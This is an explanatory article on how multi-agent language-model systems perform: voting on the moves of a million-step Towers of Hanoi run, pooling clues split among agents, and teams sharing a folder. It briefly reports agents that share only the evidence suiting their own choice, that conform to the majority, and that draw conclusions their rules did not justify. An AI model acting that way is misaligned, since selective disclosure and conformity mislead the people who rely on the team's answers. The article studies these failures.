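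Real models do worse than this formula suggests, because p falls as the work gets longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models the plan for a long task and found that they made more mistakes once their context contained earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), models followed written procedures in a single context. Before their first error, they got through 94.7 per cent of the steps in 5-step procedures, but only 36.1 per cent in 95-step ones.

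Leading models had already failed completely at Towers of Hanoi with more than about eight disks in a test at Apple, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves.

### One agent per move

Each agent in MAKER is a single call to a language model, without tools. Its prompt contains the rules of the puzzle, the position of every disk, the previous move and a strategy:

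- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise (first to second, second to third, third to first).
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

With two disks, this strategy moves the small disk to the second peg, the large disk to the third, and then the small disk onto the large one. It works for any even number of disks.

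The agent replies with its move and the new position. At least three agents answer the same question, and the software discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format. It then counts identical replies and asks more agents until one reply is k votes ahead of every other reply. The next agents start from the position in the winning reply, which is just the numbers 1 to 20 in three lists. The last agent therefore has no more to read than the first, unlike the relay players who opened ten-page documents.

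Agents can vote on a move at the same time, but the next move has to wait for the result. Splitting the work this way makes it more reliable without reducing its depth, which is still about a million sequential steps.

### What a lead of a few votes achieves

Suppose each agent gives either the right answer, with probability p, or the same wrong answer, with probability 1 − p. If k is 2, the right answer can win through the series right, wrong, right, right, which has probability p³(1 − p). Reversing every vote gives wrong, right, wrong, wrong, a series that makes the wrong answer win and has probability p(1 − p)³. The first series is p²/(1 − p)² times as likely as the second.

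Every winning series has a mirror image like this. The winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead, so for any k,

P(right answer wins) / P(wrong answer wins) = pᵏ / (1 − p)ᵏ

One answer must eventually win, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and

P(right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If agents are right 99 per cent of the time, the results for the puzzle with twenty disks are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the whole run | Chance of a perfect run |
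|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about one more call per move, and it turns a run that would probably fail into one that would almost certainly succeed. Each vote added to the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The calculation assumes a single wrong answer, which is pessimistic because several different wrong answers would split the votes.

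### The models and the run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often various models got a single move wrong. The cost estimates in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* are for a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run:

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead required | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
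| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |

GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, was almost as accurate as the reasoning model o3-mini and much cheaper. Meyerson and colleagues chose it over GPT-OSS-20B because GPT-4.1 mini's hosting service was more dependable. With a required lead of three votes, the run needed a little over three million calls by their formula, and every move was right. The run would also have been perfect under a simpler rule where the first answer to get three votes wins.

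Their formula also shows why each agent should make only one move. If each agent made 1,000 moves before the vote, only about 11 per cent of the replies would be entirely correct at GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, and the run would cost about six times as much. With 5,000 moves per agent, it would cost about 40,000 times as much. These figures assume that errors are no more frequent in longer replies, but in practice they are.

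Meyerson and colleagues call the result a multi-agent advantage, meaning that the system solved a problem no single agent could. That holds only for agents without tools, because a short program can list all the moves. They accept this, since they wanted to find out how far language models could go by themselves. A single agent can also get further if it combines tools with voting. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), one small model computed an MD5 digest, a kind of fingerprint for a file, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. It kept all its reasoning in one context and used voting to make the arithmetic reliable, though the task took far fewer steps than the million-step puzzle.

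### When agents make the same mistake

The voting formula assumes that agents make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. In an early check, GPT-4.1 mini attempted the same 10,000 moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. In the full run, if errors were independent, the first two replies should both have been wrong for one or two moves at most, but this happened for many more moves when the software accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

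Discarding those replies removed some of the shared errors. Roughly one in ten replies of more than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. In one long reply, an agent tried to move disk 2 although disk 1 was on top of it. It then counted three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, suggested that perhaps "the stacks are not as we think", and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

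The worst case was move 10,241, which took 18 votes. Disk 14 was at the bottom of the third peg and disk 2 was at the top, but some agents read the list of disks from the wrong end. They put disk 13 on the third peg when they should have moved disk 2 off it. They also wrote the new position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes. When Meyerson and colleagues collected extra votes afterwards, the right answer's lead kept growing.

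Voting can't help if agents get a move wrong more often than right. If agents are right 40 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it only 2 per cent of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a similar voting system, assumes that agents err independently because each call uses a different random seed. Different seeds vary the replies but don't change which reply the model is most likely to give.

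Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this matters. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers have to swap sides along a row with one empty cell. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. Agents again had the strategy in their prompts, and most moves were easy, but the model o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. A lead of three votes then made the wrong answer more likely to win. The percentage of runs that succeeded was:

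| | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on single moves | 76 | 16 | 0 |
| LEAD | 100 | 56 | 76 |

LEAD, their own method, first has several agents propose the next move and accepts it if they all agree. If they don't, it has agents write out eight moves at a time, starting from either the current position or the one before. It discards any reply that contradicts the moves already made, and tallies the remaining replies' answers for the current move. This helps because a move can be easier to get right in the middle of a sequence. On GPT-5.2's hardest move with n = 15, the model was right half the time when it started at that move, 74 per cent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

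So an agent can have too little context as well as too much. But with the extra context, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution at n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves. A remedy that uses fewer tokens might have worked. On the hardest moves, o4-mini mostly went wrong by dropping a checker when it copied out a long row of reds. MAKER's software discards any reply that doesn't list each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once, and a similar count of checkers would have caught this error. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers. They also found that different models struggle with largely different moves, so a vote among several models might help too.

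### Following a plan and finding one

MAKER's designers had decided what counted as a step, and the prompt included the method for choosing each move, so the agents didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Cognizant describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the factored cognition hypothesis, which also requires someone to find pieces that workers can solve separately.

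Meyerson and colleagues reply that they deliberately separated execution from insight, because it is hard to tell which one failed when a test mixes them. They add that models usually suggest the same strategy themselves when not given one. This defence is reasonable for a famous puzzle, but it offers little evidence about problems whose solution nobody has written down.

The researchers also propose having agents vote on how to divide a problem, and they tested this on multiplication. An agent splits a problem into two simpler ones and says how to combine the answers. For example, it might split 48,213 × 67,305 into 48,213 × 67,000 plus 48,213 × 305. Other agents vote on which proposed split to use. The system then splits the smaller problems in the same way, up to a fixed depth, and agents also vote on the answers and on each combined result. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every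 five-digit problem in the test and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. This goes beyond the Hanoi experiment because the agents chose how to divide the problem, although textbooks describe many ways to split a multiplication.

Plans are harder to vote on than moves because two good plans rarely have the same wording. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts at each problem improved scores by only 2 percentage points on one set of programming tasks, since correct programs can also look quite different. In the multiplication test, agents voted by comparing the proposals, so the proposals didn't have to match, but the result then depends on how well those agents can recognise a good plan.

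*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) suggests which work still needs a strong model. An ordinary program divided the work into small steps, and model size made little difference on four of the five tasks. The fifth task was to name an unlabelled shape from a description of its features, the step that would have replaced the human author. Nobody had a way to divide this task, and small models scored between 67 and 89 per cent on it, while Claude Opus and Claude Fable scored 100.

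Other systems, which don't extend MAKER, divide tasks themselves. In *TaReD* (2026), an agent refines its plan as it discovers which tools it has. If the task is to read a deadline in an email and add it to a to-do list, the agent looks for email tools, splits the task in two, and records that the second part needs the date from the first. In *QED* (2026), a system for writing mathematical proofs, one agent draws up a plan in which every step is a precise statement, another writes the proof, and others check it. If the basic approach turns out to be flawed, the system replaces the plan.

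MAKER has no way to do that. With 19 disks, its strategy would move the whole stack to the second peg instead of the third. Every agent would have followed its instructions correctly, and voting on individual moves would not reveal the error.

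## Clues held by different agents

In the Towers of Hanoi run, each agent received everything it needed to choose its move. In many other teams, each agent has only part of the evidence and doesn't know what the others have. Psychologists study this problem in people with a design called a hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. All members of a group get the same facts, which favour a wrong option, and each also gets a private clue. The group can identify the right option only by combining these clues.

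Suppose three agents must choose a venue for a charity dinner. They all know that the hall is cheapest, the school costs a little more and the museum costs the most. They also know that the hall has two entrances and that some guests use wheelchairs. Each agent has one private clue:

- Agent A knows that builders have blocked the hall's front entrance.
- Agent B knows that the hall's back entrance has steps.
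- Agent C knows that the school has another booking that evening.

The best choice depends on which clues come out:

| Clues the group has | Best choice on that evidence |
|---|---|
| None, or any one | Hall |
| A's and C's, or B's and C's | Hall |
| A's and B's | School |
| All three | Museum |

Before they talk, all three agents prefer the hall, so they would all vote for the wrong option even though none of them has reasoned badly. Agent B may never mention the steps, because nothing in its context suggests that the guests can't use the front entrance.

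### How people do

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled the results of 25 years of hidden-profile experiments. According to the summary by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, groups discussed much more of the shared information than of the private clues, and they were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

An AI facilitator may help bring out private facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups revealed more of these facts when a language model facilitated the discussion for the whole group than without a facilitator.

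Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave the same three hidden-profile tasks to groups of four people and groups of four GPT-4.1 agents. The percentage who chose the right option was:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
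| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts but worse when it had to get some of them from others.

### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks first released in May 2025. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from psychology experiments and selected the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 wrote. They kept the ones that GPT-4.1 could usually solve with all the facts but rarely with only the shared facts and one clue.

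In one task, four agents must evacuate a village. The shared facts favour a city across a bridge or a town beyond a tunnel. One agent's clue is that the river is just below the bridge, and another's is that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third agent's clue is that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth's is that a fire has blocked the truck. Together the clues rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the villagers should drive to a nearby hill.

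Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups of agents with the facts divided among them were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in a group, with 67 per cent, compared with 98 per cent when a single agent had all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion, and the larger GPT-5 models did little better in groups than the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

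Newer models have replaced all of these, but the gap remains. In Babu and colleagues' tests on HiddenBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored 43 per cent when agents simply took turns speaking and 95 per cent when it had all the facts.

Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points with three agents but less than one point with seven. Li and colleagues used different tasks for each group size, and only five for each size above four, so the exact figures mean little. A decline makes sense, though, because a larger group has more clues to share, and missing one can lead to a wrong answer.

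### Failing to share a clue and failing to use it

A group can miss the right answer because a clue never comes out, or because it comes out and nobody acts on it. To separate these failures, Li and colleagues changed how the discussion worked on 18 of the tasks. The percentage of right answers was:

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent sums up each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
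| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6 | 98.2 |

They conclude that the agents can use clues but fail to mention them in discussion. That is convincing for GPT-4.1. But for Gemini, the summaries helped a great deal even though they contained only what agents had already said, which suggests that the agents had mentioned some clues without using them. The tasks also make clues easy to use, since all the facts fit in a few lines.

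The set-up also discouraged sharing, because the instructions asked agents for one or two sentences at a time and didn't say that other agents had different facts. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 23 to 37 per cent when the instructions mentioned that agents had different facts, and to 47 per cent when they told agents to share everything. Both scores were still well below the 73 per cent it scored with all the facts.

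### Newer models share what suits their case

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, ran similar tests in August and September 2026. They used nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8, but not the strongest models of the year. In their main task, five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates. Every finding counts equally, so the better candidate is the one with more findings in her favour.

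All the agents can see three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also has two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. Each agent therefore sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, although the combined evidence favors the stronger candidate by eleven to eight.

Now suppose each agent shares only the finding that supports its current choice. The shared evidence then favors the weaker candidate eight to one. Although every statement is true, the group is further from the right answer than it was before sharing.

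The reasoning models tended to do this. Mansuri and colleagues measured how often the shared evidence was enough to settle the question, and how often the team then answered correctly. Since teams almost never succeeded without enough evidence,

accuracy ≈ P(shared evidence is enough) × P(right answer | shared evidence is enough)

GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, was better at bringing evidence into the discussion. The newer reasoning models were better at using that evidence, but GPT-4o mini gained more from discussion overall.

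They also worked out when a small minority with the right answer can win over a group. Let c be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. Let a be the chance that it then adopts that answer privately too. Finally, let γ be the net rate at which agents who say what they think, and see others disagree, move towards the right answer. Each round, the size of the minority is multiplied by about

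1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

so it grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. With c at 0.4, the minority grows by 16 per cent a round, and with c at 0.7 it shrinks by 17 per cent.

As the model predicts, discussion helped less when c was further above the threshold, on both the hiring task and HiddenBench. The pattern also held for medical diagnoses but was unclear for questions that required several linked facts. The model leaves out the content of the clues, so it underestimates how often one decisive clue changes a group's answer.

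To estimate a, the researchers asked each agent for its answer in a separate call and promised that no other agent would see it. When software published these private answers in place of the public ones, only GPT-4o mini gained more from discussion. The three newer models in this test gave the same answers in private as in public, so their main problem was that they stopped disagreeing, not that they hid their disagreement.

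### Numbers divided among a hundred agents

Agents can also fail when their instructions make the division obvious, as in Silo-Bench, where Liu and colleagues divided the input of algorithmic tasks. Between the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, and the hardest, such as sorting, there is a middle level. It includes running totals, where each agent mainly needs information from its neighbours. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rates for each size of team, in per cent, were:

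| Agents | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tasks | 85 | 72 | 69 | 66 | 38 | 41 |
| Middle level | 62 | 55 | 28 | 30 | 17 | 14 |
| Hardest tasks | 36 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The input grew with the team, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding agents. When GPT-OSS-120B worked alone with all the input, it scored 97 per cent on the easiest tasks at the size meant for two agents and 20 per cent at the size meant for a hundred. Teams of a hundred scored 10 per cent, so dividing the input made the results worse, but the larger tasks were already too hard for one agent to answer directly.

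The agents often organised themselves sensibly. They sent their results to one agent to find a maximum, and wrote mostly to their neighbours to compute running totals. But on the hardest tasks, an agent that became the leader received more data than it could handle, and teams with a leader did worse.

Liu and colleagues analysed 301 runs and found that in 37 per cent, agents answered before they had enough information. One agent answered 208 instead of 114 after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In 30 per cent of runs the agents gave conflicting answers, and in 29 per cent an agent had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems. Liu and colleagues stress the failure to combine information, but they found that answering too early was more common.

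All three models in this study date from 2025. An agent that can run code could also do most of these calculations easily once it had the data, so the early-stopping results are more likely to matter for current agents than the arithmetic results.

### A logic puzzle with its rules divided

Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (2026), divided the rules of a puzzle instead of its data. Four houses stand in a row, and each has a different owner, colour, pet and drink. All the agents know that the first house has a bird, that Bob drinks tea in the second house, which is blue, and that Carol drinks coffee in the third. Each agent also has two rules of its own:

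- Agent A knows that Alice's house is red and that the bird's owner drinks milk.
- Agent B knows that the green house is immediately to the right of the blue one and that the dog lives next door to Bob.
- Agent C knows that David isn't in the first house and that the fish isn't in the yellow house.

The agents can't send each other messages. In each round a planner, which is a language model, chooses an agent and a question, and software adds the agent's conclusions to a shared record. The puzzle can take as few as four turns:

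1. Agent C puts David in the fourth house, which leaves the first for Alice.
2. Agent A makes the first house red and gives Alice milk, which leaves water for David.
3. Agent B makes the third house green and puts the dog there, which leaves yellow for the fourth.
4. Agent C rules out the fish for the yellow house, so the fish lives in the second house and the cat in the fourth.

This assumes that each agent draws every conclusion its rules and the shared record allow. In the experiment, language-model agents solved the puzzle in 48 rounds with rules in English and in 40 with rules in a format like that of Prolog, a logic programming language. A team of actual logic programs took only valid steps but got stuck, making progress in just five rounds before stopping after 31.

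Osama and colleagues blame the planner, which kept asking similar questions. They also point out that the successful agents didn't keep to the division of rules. With rules in English, the agents ruled out four possibilities that their own rules didn't justify, and with Prolog-style rules they ruled out twelve, so some of the apparent teamwork may have been guessing.

This is a single puzzle, and asking the agents in turn might have solved it without a planner. With extra checks on the planner's steps, the logic programs reached the full solution. But the unjustified steps matter for any experiment on divided reasoning, because a right answer doesn't show that the agents reached it by combining their separate clues.

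### Getting the clues into the open

A short set of discussion rules can recover much of the performance a group loses when clues are split between agents. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted. On 18 HiddenBench tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 4 to 80 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17 to 73 per cent. The rules don't specify which facts are private, but they rely on each agent having few enough facts for the important one to come up in two rounds.

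Making one agent argue against the others is less dependable. On the three original tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's score from 23 to 49 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent.

Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, adapts its requests to the discussion. After each message, every agent rates how likely each option is, and the software estimates whether the message added new evidence or repeated old points. It then asks for one of four things: a challenge to the leading option, an explanation of a disagreement, a fact that nobody has mentioned, or a contribution from an agent that has said little. In the venue example, if Agent A repeated that the hall was cheap, the software might ask Agent B for a new fact, and Agent B could then mention the steps.

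Twelve models averaged 83 per cent on HiddenBench when fixed rules chose the requests. They averaged 26 per cent when agents simply took turns, and 70 per cent when each agent had all the facts but didn't discuss them. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version of Consilience did at least as well as agents that had all the facts. Discussion gives agents more chances to notice a mistake, so the result doesn't show that dividing the evidence itself helped.

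Before Consilience commits to a request, its software tries out all four and scores how the discussion would continue after each one. After calibration on earlier discussions, it can give a statistical guarantee that the request it proposes will usually score close to the best of the four. The score measures things like agreement and new evidence, so the guarantee does not cover whether the final answer is right. This check requires many extra model calls, and the same rules still averaged 82 per cent without it.

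Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the requests themselves. When an agent is asked for a fact that nobody has mentioned, it gets a hint that such facts may exist, which the agents that simply took turns did not get.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained small models to share better without being asked. Each agent saw part of a table that rated four options on five attributes, and the team had to find the option with the highest total. Because software knew the whole table, it could calculate how much each message helped:

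value of a message = sum over teammates of log₂(P after / P before)

Here P is the probability the teammate should assign to the right option, given what it knows. A message that raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates is worth two bits. Repeating a rating everyone already has is worth nothing. The training also rewarded useful questions and correct use of the replies.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 64 to 75 per cent on HiddenBench and from 64 to 69 per cent on Silo-Bench, neither of which was used in training. Rewarding only the team's final answers raised the HiddenBench score to just 67 per cent. On HiddenBench, the share of private facts that agents revealed rose from 69 to 74 per cent. The method needs practice tasks for which software can calculate the value of every message, and that calculation is much harder for a medical case or a contract dispute.

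Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 64 per cent on HiddenBench in tests by Chen and colleagues, but only 15 per cent in tests by Babu and colleagues when its agents took turns. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and the way software runs a discussion can matter more than this kind of training.

Mansuri and colleagues found two simple changes that made discussion more useful for the newer models. One was telling agents to give an honest answer even if everyone else disagreed. The other was turning off the models' reasoning, or setting it as low as possible, which helped all six models they tried it on. Agents were then less likely to adopt the majority's answer. The drawback is that reasoning also helped teams use evidence once they had it.

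Evidence can also be wrong. In a disaster-response task in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 0.91 with all the information but 0.17 when agents had to combine information that was divided among them and partly unreliable. The paper's method raised the score to 0.81. Having agents share everything is a poor remedy if they then treat false reports as fact.

Agents with large amounts of private information can't reveal all of it. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) considers having them exchange proposed actions instead, and argues that they also need to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret each other's. That could help when some agents have good reason to doubt the leading option. It would fail in the venue example, where all three agents would propose the hall with little reason for doubt, so someone would have to ask about the entrances.

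## Teams that share a folder, compared with agents working alone

In the hidden-profile tests, each agent started with a clue that the others lacked. Agents that start with the same information soon know different things too, because each tries something different. If they share a folder, one agent can use another's discovery while both are still working.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested how much this helps. They ran several copies of a model at once, each with its own context, and gave them all the same task. The team had no manager and no assigned roles. Its shared folder held:

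- a log of findings that agents could add to but not rewrite
- a list of ideas that had failed
- a board with the score of each attempt
- numbered slots where agents declared which approach they were taking
- an empty file for any rules the agents wanted to make

The agents had instructions to take different approaches and to look for flaws in the leading idea. They could adopt a teammate's approach only if its measured result was clearly better, their own approach was blocked, or time was running out, and even then they had to keep something different. After three attempts in a row without improvement, an agent had to try something fundamentally different.

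Team@k is the result of k agents that share a folder, and best@k is the best result of k agents that work alone. Each agent has the same budget in both cases, so best@k already includes the benefit of having k attempts. Some of the difference may come from the instructions. Park and colleagues describe the advice to change approach when stuck only as part of the team's prompt, but it could also help an agent working alone.

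### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games played on a grid, in which an agent has to discover the rules, the goal and the controls by playing. Each of the 25 public games has six to ten levels, and an agent can use up to five times as many actions on a level as the human benchmark. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and counted a run as a success only if an agent cleared every level. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve these games easily, so a team of them would have little room to do better than one agent working alone.

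| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent working alone | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Agents working alone needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

All the successes came from four games:

| Game | Best of five alone | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 40% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 8% | 15% |

The difference is most striking on LP85, where agents working alone failed all 64 attempts and teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20.

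The figure of 33 agents is much less certain. Agents working alone solved AR25 and SB26 once each in 64 attempts, and half of the successes expected from a group of 33 depend on those two runs. The figure would have been 21 if they had solved each game twice, and no number of agents would have matched the team if they had solved neither.

Neither teams nor single agents cleared every level in any of the other 21 games. Teams of five got further than the best of five agents working alone on 18 of the 25 games and fell behind on seven, but never by as much as a full level. The average team member also improved, scoring 8.9 per cent on a measure that compares an agent's actions with a human's, about the same as the best of five agents working alone.

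The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of agents working alone, so the main comparison gives the teams an advantage. But matching their success rates by adding more separate agents would have taken 3.8 times as many tokens as the team of three used and 4.9 times as many as the team of five. The agents working alone were ahead until about 400,000 tokens per agent, which Park and colleagues attribute to the overhead of coordinating.

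They also compared teams and single agents given the same total number of actions on LP85 and SB26. A single agent with five times the usual allowance solved LP85 at most 10 per cent of the time and never solved SB26, so extra actions alone didn't explain the teams' success. When five agents shared one agent's allowance, they did worse than one agent on both games.

### Packing shapes and shrinking a program

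Teams also did well on two longer tasks with a numerical score. One was to write a program that packs shapes made of square cells into the smallest possible rectangle, scored by the average share of the rectangle that the shapes fill. The other was to write the smallest program that recognises at least 99.4 per cent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset.

| Task | Model | Hours | Team size | Best agent alone | Best team | Previous best |
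|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Packing | Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 4 | 0.891 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Packing | Opus 4.6 | 72 | 4 | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Digits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 4 | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |

The record packing score came from three agents that each supplied part of the method. The first noticed that placing pieces as low as possible left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. It proposed choosing the position where a piece touches the most filled cells, but its program was slow, and the score hardly changed for half an hour. The second agent read the idea in the log and wrote its own version without looking at the first agent's code. Its version was fast enough to try every orientation of each piece, which raised the score past 0.90. The third counted the walls of the box as filled cells, so pieces fitted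 snugly into corners.

In the digit task, one agent's program took 1,993 bytes when the team's best took 1,970. The agent combined its own way of saving space with a teammate's design for the final scoring step, and got down to 1,959 bytes. The teammate then saved two more bytes by reordering some numbers.

The packing results compare the best runs, so they show what a team can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. For the three-hour test, Park and colleagues ran 20 teams of three and 60 single agents, so the total agent-hours were equal. They ran only two teams for each of the 72-hour tests. For the digits, they ran one team and four single agents. The team's final program recognised 9,941 of 10,000 test images, one more than it needed. Agents could get many candidate programs tested, so the team may have found one that happened to suit those images, although the single agents had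 the same chance.

### Why shared progress saves time

Suppose a task needs three improvements, one after another. Working alone, agent A would take 1 hour, 6 hours and 2 hours to find them, and agent B would take 5, 1 and 4. A would finish in 9 hours and B in 10. If they share each improvement as soon as one of them finds it, they finish in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours. In general,

time for the best agent alone = the smallest, over all agents, of (the sum of that agent's times)

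time for a team = the sum, over all steps, of (the shortest time any agent takes)

The team's time can never be longer, as long as sharing costs nothing and every agent can use the others' improvements. Park and colleagues work out how much this matters when the chance of finding the next improvement is the same every minute, however long an agent has been looking. Suppose four agents have five hours for a job that would take one agent ten hours on average. The chance that they finish is:

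| | Ten improvements, one hour each on average | One breakthrough, ten hours on average |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four agents alone | 12% | 86% |
| Team of four | 99.5% | 86% |

When a task depends on a single breakthrough, the agents have no partial progress to share. If all four repeat each other's work on the same idea, they do no better than one agent.

A single agent with 20 hours would also have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding the ten improvements, since a team can't do a task with much less total work than one agent needs. The team saves work only compared with agents that repeat one another's discoveries. On LP85, however, the single agent with five times the actions did much worse than the team, probably because a real agent can get stuck on a bad idea that a teammate with a different context may not share.

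Park and colleagues found no such advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. One Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time, and a team of two succeeded 60.7 per cent of the time. When two agents worked separately, at least one succeeded 62.4 per cent of the time. The difference between the team and the two separate agents is only one or two tasks. The comparison also favoured the separate agents, because the official checker could accept either of their results, whereas the team submitted only one.

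Agents working on these tasks often couldn't tell how well they were doing. In a task about mailing-list software, the available test checked that people could subscribe, but not that they could unsubscribe or receive announcements. An agent that adopted a teammate's version because it passed this test might be copying a mistake. Park and colleagues conclude that sharing helps most when agents can check partial progress reliably and often.

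### What a shared folder must guarantee

Two agents might both see that a slot is free and both write their names in it. The later name would replace the earlier one, and both agents might think the slot was theirs. To prevent this, Park and colleagues had each agent claim a slot by creating a folder with that slot's number. The operating system creates the folder for only one of them, even if both ask at the same moment. Programmers call such an operation atomic, because no other program can act halfway through it.

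This stops two agents from claiming the same slot, but not from choosing the same approach. The instructions tell each agent to write down its approach, read the others, and change its own if an agent with a lower slot number has the same one. Suppose the agent in slot 1 writes and reads before the agent in slot 0 has written anything. It sees no conflict and starts work. If the agent in slot 0 then writes down the same approach, it sees the conflict but has the lower number, so the rule doesn't require either agent to change.

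Agents can also act on outdated information. Suppose an agent reads that the team's best program takes 1,983 bytes and spends an hour cutting its own to 1,975. Meanwhile, a teammate saves one that takes 1,970. If the first agent then saves its program without checking again, it replaces a better one. Park and colleagues told agents to lock the file, compare their program with the current best and save theirs only if it was smaller. The lock stops two agents from saving at once, but it works only if every agent follows the instructions.

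Computer engineers use precise rules, called consistency models, for when and in what order one processor's changes become visible to others. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need similar rules and a way to handle conflicting or outdated records. They report that nobody has formally defined consistency for teams of agents.

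The problem is harder for agents partly because their records can contradict each other even when no file has been overwritten. If one agent writes that a server failed because of its disk and another blames the network, an agent that reads both notes has to decide which to believe. An agent also has copies of old records in its context, and correcting a file doesn't change those copies.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave each team of up to five agents 20 small programming jobs. Some teams had their jobs assigned in advance, while in others the agents chose their own. Agents that chose their own jobs sometimes edited the same file at once, replaced a teammate's finished work or started a job before the ones it depended on were done. Their teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36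 times for teams with assigned jobs.

Assigning jobs in advance has a drawback too, because agents have to wait for the slowest one. When most jobs depended on one another, these teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were barely faster.

The agents in Park and colleagues' study also chose their own work. But each could build a complete solution in a private folder, so they had much less to coordinate than programmers who needed one another's files.

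### When one agent does better

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues give the strongest evidence against using teams by default. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. To make the comparison fair, they limited the total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

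The table shows how the success rates of two kinds of team differed from that of a single agent. In one, agents worked independently and software joined their answers. In the other, a manager assigned the work and combined the results.

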